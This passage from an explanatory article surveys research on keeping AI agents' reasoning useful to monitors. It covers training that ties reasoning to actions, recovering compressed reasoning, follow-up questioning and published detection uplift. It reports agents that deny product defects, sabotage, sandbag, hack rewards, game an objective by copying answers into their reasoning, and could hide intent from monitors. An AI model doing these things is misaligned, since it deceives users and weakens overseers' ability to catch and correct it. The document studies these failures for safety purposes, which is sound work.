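Anwar and colleagues checked how the behaviour had changed by giving the new model's reasoning to the old checkpoint and having it write the code. The old checkpoint solved 47.6% of problems with the new reasoning and 12.0% with its own. The new model solved 48.2% with the same new reasoning. Almost all of the gain therefore came from the new reasoning rather than from better code for the same reasoning. This is consistent with replacement and suggests that the constraint worked as intended.

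The earlier example with two suspicion scores shows roughly how much this could help a combined monitor. If the monitor's verdicts came from normally distributed scores, its signal rose from about −0.3 to 0.95 without the constraint and to 1.44 with it. Combined with the same independent action signal of 1.5, and with refitted weights, the monitor would catch about 29% of sabotage without the constraint and 40% with it at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 20% for the action score alone. By this measure, the constrained model is easier to monitor, despite its lower catch rate in the table.

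That calculation assumes that new information in the reasoning is independent of what the actions already show. This is optimistic, because the training rewards reasoning for predicting the output, and a monitor that reads the actions already has the output. The monitor in this experiment also saw only the reasoning, so the result does not measure how much a monitor would gain from reading the full transcript instead of the actions alone.

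The method also worked on a model that had never trained against a monitor. Anwar and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B to reproduce a customer-support agent, designed by Haskins and colleagues, that learned from synthetic documents to deny known product defects. Before constrained training, the agent denied the defect in 55.6% of the relevant runs, and a reasoning-only monitor caught 39.5% of the denials. After it, the agent denied the defect in 24.5% of runs, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials. The denial rate had been as low as 14.1% at an earlier step, so longer training did not steadily improve behaviour.

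### Recovering compressed reasoning

Anwar and colleagues tested their method on a GPT-OSS-120B model that had trained for 200 steps with a length penalty. On GPQA-Diamond, this compression had cut the model's median reasoning from 881 tokens to 261 and its monitorability score from 3.794 to 3.480. They report that the method's extra training raised the median to 384 tokens and the score to 3.657, recovering 56.3% of the lost score while keeping 80.2% of the token savings. The method also recovered 42.4% of the loss on MMLU-Pro and 23.6% on AIME, although the model had trained on neither.

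A developer could have got much the same result by compressing less. After only 100 steps of compression, the model's reasoning on GPQA-Diamond had a median length of 367 tokens and scored 3.617, both close to the recovered model's figures. On AIME, the 100-step model scored higher than the recovered one (3.734 against 3.685) with slightly shorter reasoning, but it solved fewer problems. The method is therefore more useful for repairing a model that has already been compressed than for justifying further compression. Like the compression results, these scores don't measure how many more hacks a monitor would catch.

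Stronger evidence that the method helps monitors comes from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model whose reasoning nobody had deliberately degraded. Anwar and colleagues trained it on three sets of harmful requests and used two monitors to predict from partial reasoning whether the response would be safe. Balanced accuracy, the average of a monitor's accuracy on safe and unsafe responses, rose by 3 to 11 percentage points.

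### Is training for monitorability also pressure?

A developer who uses this objective rewards some reasoning text and discourages other text, which restraint rules out. A model could learn to write reasoning that looks informative while still being able to hide things when it matters.

Anwar and colleagues reply that their objective uses no feedback from a monitor, so training does not give the model a particular monitor to evade. The objective also creates a different incentive, because it rewards an agent for strengthening the link between its reasoning and its actions. But they acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate its reasoning.

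They tested for this with part of the CoT-Control suite. After adjustment for length, the compressed model followed instructions about its reasoning in 6.1% of cases, and the recovered models did so in 6.0% and 7.0%, depending on the budget. The new training therefore made little difference. The original model's rate was 3.2%, so the training did not undo the increase that came with compression. The length adjustment relies on an average relationship from other models, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

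In the earlier paper, Anwar and colleagues tried to get GPT-OSS-120B to game the reward by telling it how the reward worked. One obvious way to do so is to copy the answer into the reasoning, though this adds little reward when the answer is just as predictable from the other attempts. With an ordinary prompt, 3.8% of the model's reasoning traces contained the answer at least twice. That rose to 55.1% when the model was told that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. A judge model found an explicit intention to game the reward in only about 1% of cases. The researchers saw no meaningful effect on the information estimate, although it was about a quarter higher than with the ordinary prompt. More capable models might find better ways to game the reward.

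The objective also rewards information about any part of the output, so an agent could earn the reward without revealing anything about misconduct. The improved catch rates show that this did not happen much in the experiments. But Anwar and colleagues have not established whether the gains survive further training or renewed pressure to evade a monitor, or extend to naturally occurring failures in stronger agents. Until someone tests this, the method seems best suited to repairing reasoning known to be damaged. Using it on a model whose reasoning is still informative would put a working safeguard at some risk for a modest gain.

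### Longer reasoning and follow-up questions

A developer can also get more information from an agent without changing its training. Guan and colleagues point out that reasoning effort is currently set at deployment, so a company can replace a large model at low effort with a smaller one that reasons for longer, if it accepts the extra running cost (the monitorability tax described earlier).

The overhead of using a smaller model depends on how much longer it has to reason. Suppose it needs a quarter of the computation for each word but writes ten times as many words. The agent then uses 2.5 times as much computation, and its monitor has to read ten times as much reasoning. The user also waits longer if the extra length outweighs the smaller model's speed.

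Developers can add to the reasoning record by asking the agent follow-up questions after it has acted. In the delivery-date run, the developer could ask why all the tests now pass. The agent reasons again before answering, and the monitor reads the new reasoning along with the original. Guan and colleagues report that follow-up questions substantially improved monitorability in many of their environments, but they call the finding preliminary.

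Questioning the agent suits cases where its original reasoning was too short to explain a doubtful action. A developer could save money by questioning the agent only about runs with middling suspicion scores, but this would miss hacks that look harmless in both its reasoning and its actions. If an action can't be undone, such as deleting a database, the developer has to question the agent before the action takes effect.

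An agent's answers to questions about its actions afterward are weaker evidence than the reasoning it needed in order to act. The agent may reconstruct a plausible motive that played no part in its decision, and the question may reveal that someone is checking. Concrete questions, such as which files the agent changed and why, are therefore safer than asking whether it behaved well, because the monitor can compare the answers with the tool calls. Developers should also keep the follow-up reasoning and answers out of the reward, as they would the original reasoning.

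### Publishing detection under all three views

All of these methods require developers to know whether the reasoning still helps. Davies and Bearman propose that developers publish, every quarter or with each new model, how well monitors detect harmful behaviour from actions alone, from reasoning alone and from the full transcript. Developers would report results for each type of threat as well as an overall uplift score. One test scenario would contain biased reasoning that might persuade a monitor to excuse harmful behaviour. The full-transcript monitor could do worse than the action-only one in that scenario, and developers would have to report that too.

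The separate results matter because, as Davies and Bearman explain, uplift can shrink either because the reasoning has become too poor to help or because monitors have become better at reading actions. The invented catch rates below, all at the same false positive rate, show how an uplift score alone could fail to distinguish these causes.

| Model | Action-only | Reasoning-only | Full transcript | Uplift |
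|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 50% | 70% | 80% | 30 points |
| New model, less informative reasoning | 50% | 35% | 60% | 10 points |
| New model, easier to judge from its actions | 75% | 70% | 85% | 10 points |

Uplift falls by the same amount for both new models, but the full-transcript monitor misses 40% of one model's harmful runs and 15% of the other's. Both changes can also happen at once, as OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra showed.

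Davies and Bearman suggest that developers reconsider how much priority to give to preserving the reasoning if uplift shrinks. Lowering the priority makes sense if action-only monitors have improved across all the important threats. It would be a mistake if uplift shrank because the reasoning had deteriorated, which would be a reason to repair it. Even improved action-only monitors may not catch sandbagging, which can leave no evidence in the actions.

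Davies and Bearman don't prescribe particular benchmarks, partly because developers might optimise for them, but this lets developers choose tests that make their models look good and makes companies' results harder to compare. They give uplift only 2 out of 5 for external verifiability, since outsiders need the raw reasoning to repeat the measurements. They therefore recommend giving access to qualified third parties, such as government bodies and evaluators working inside the companies.

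Companies might prevent a decline in monitorability if publishing it would embarrass them. In the only clear test so far, OpenAI disclosed that Astra's monitorability had declined and released the model anyway, which is not encouraging.
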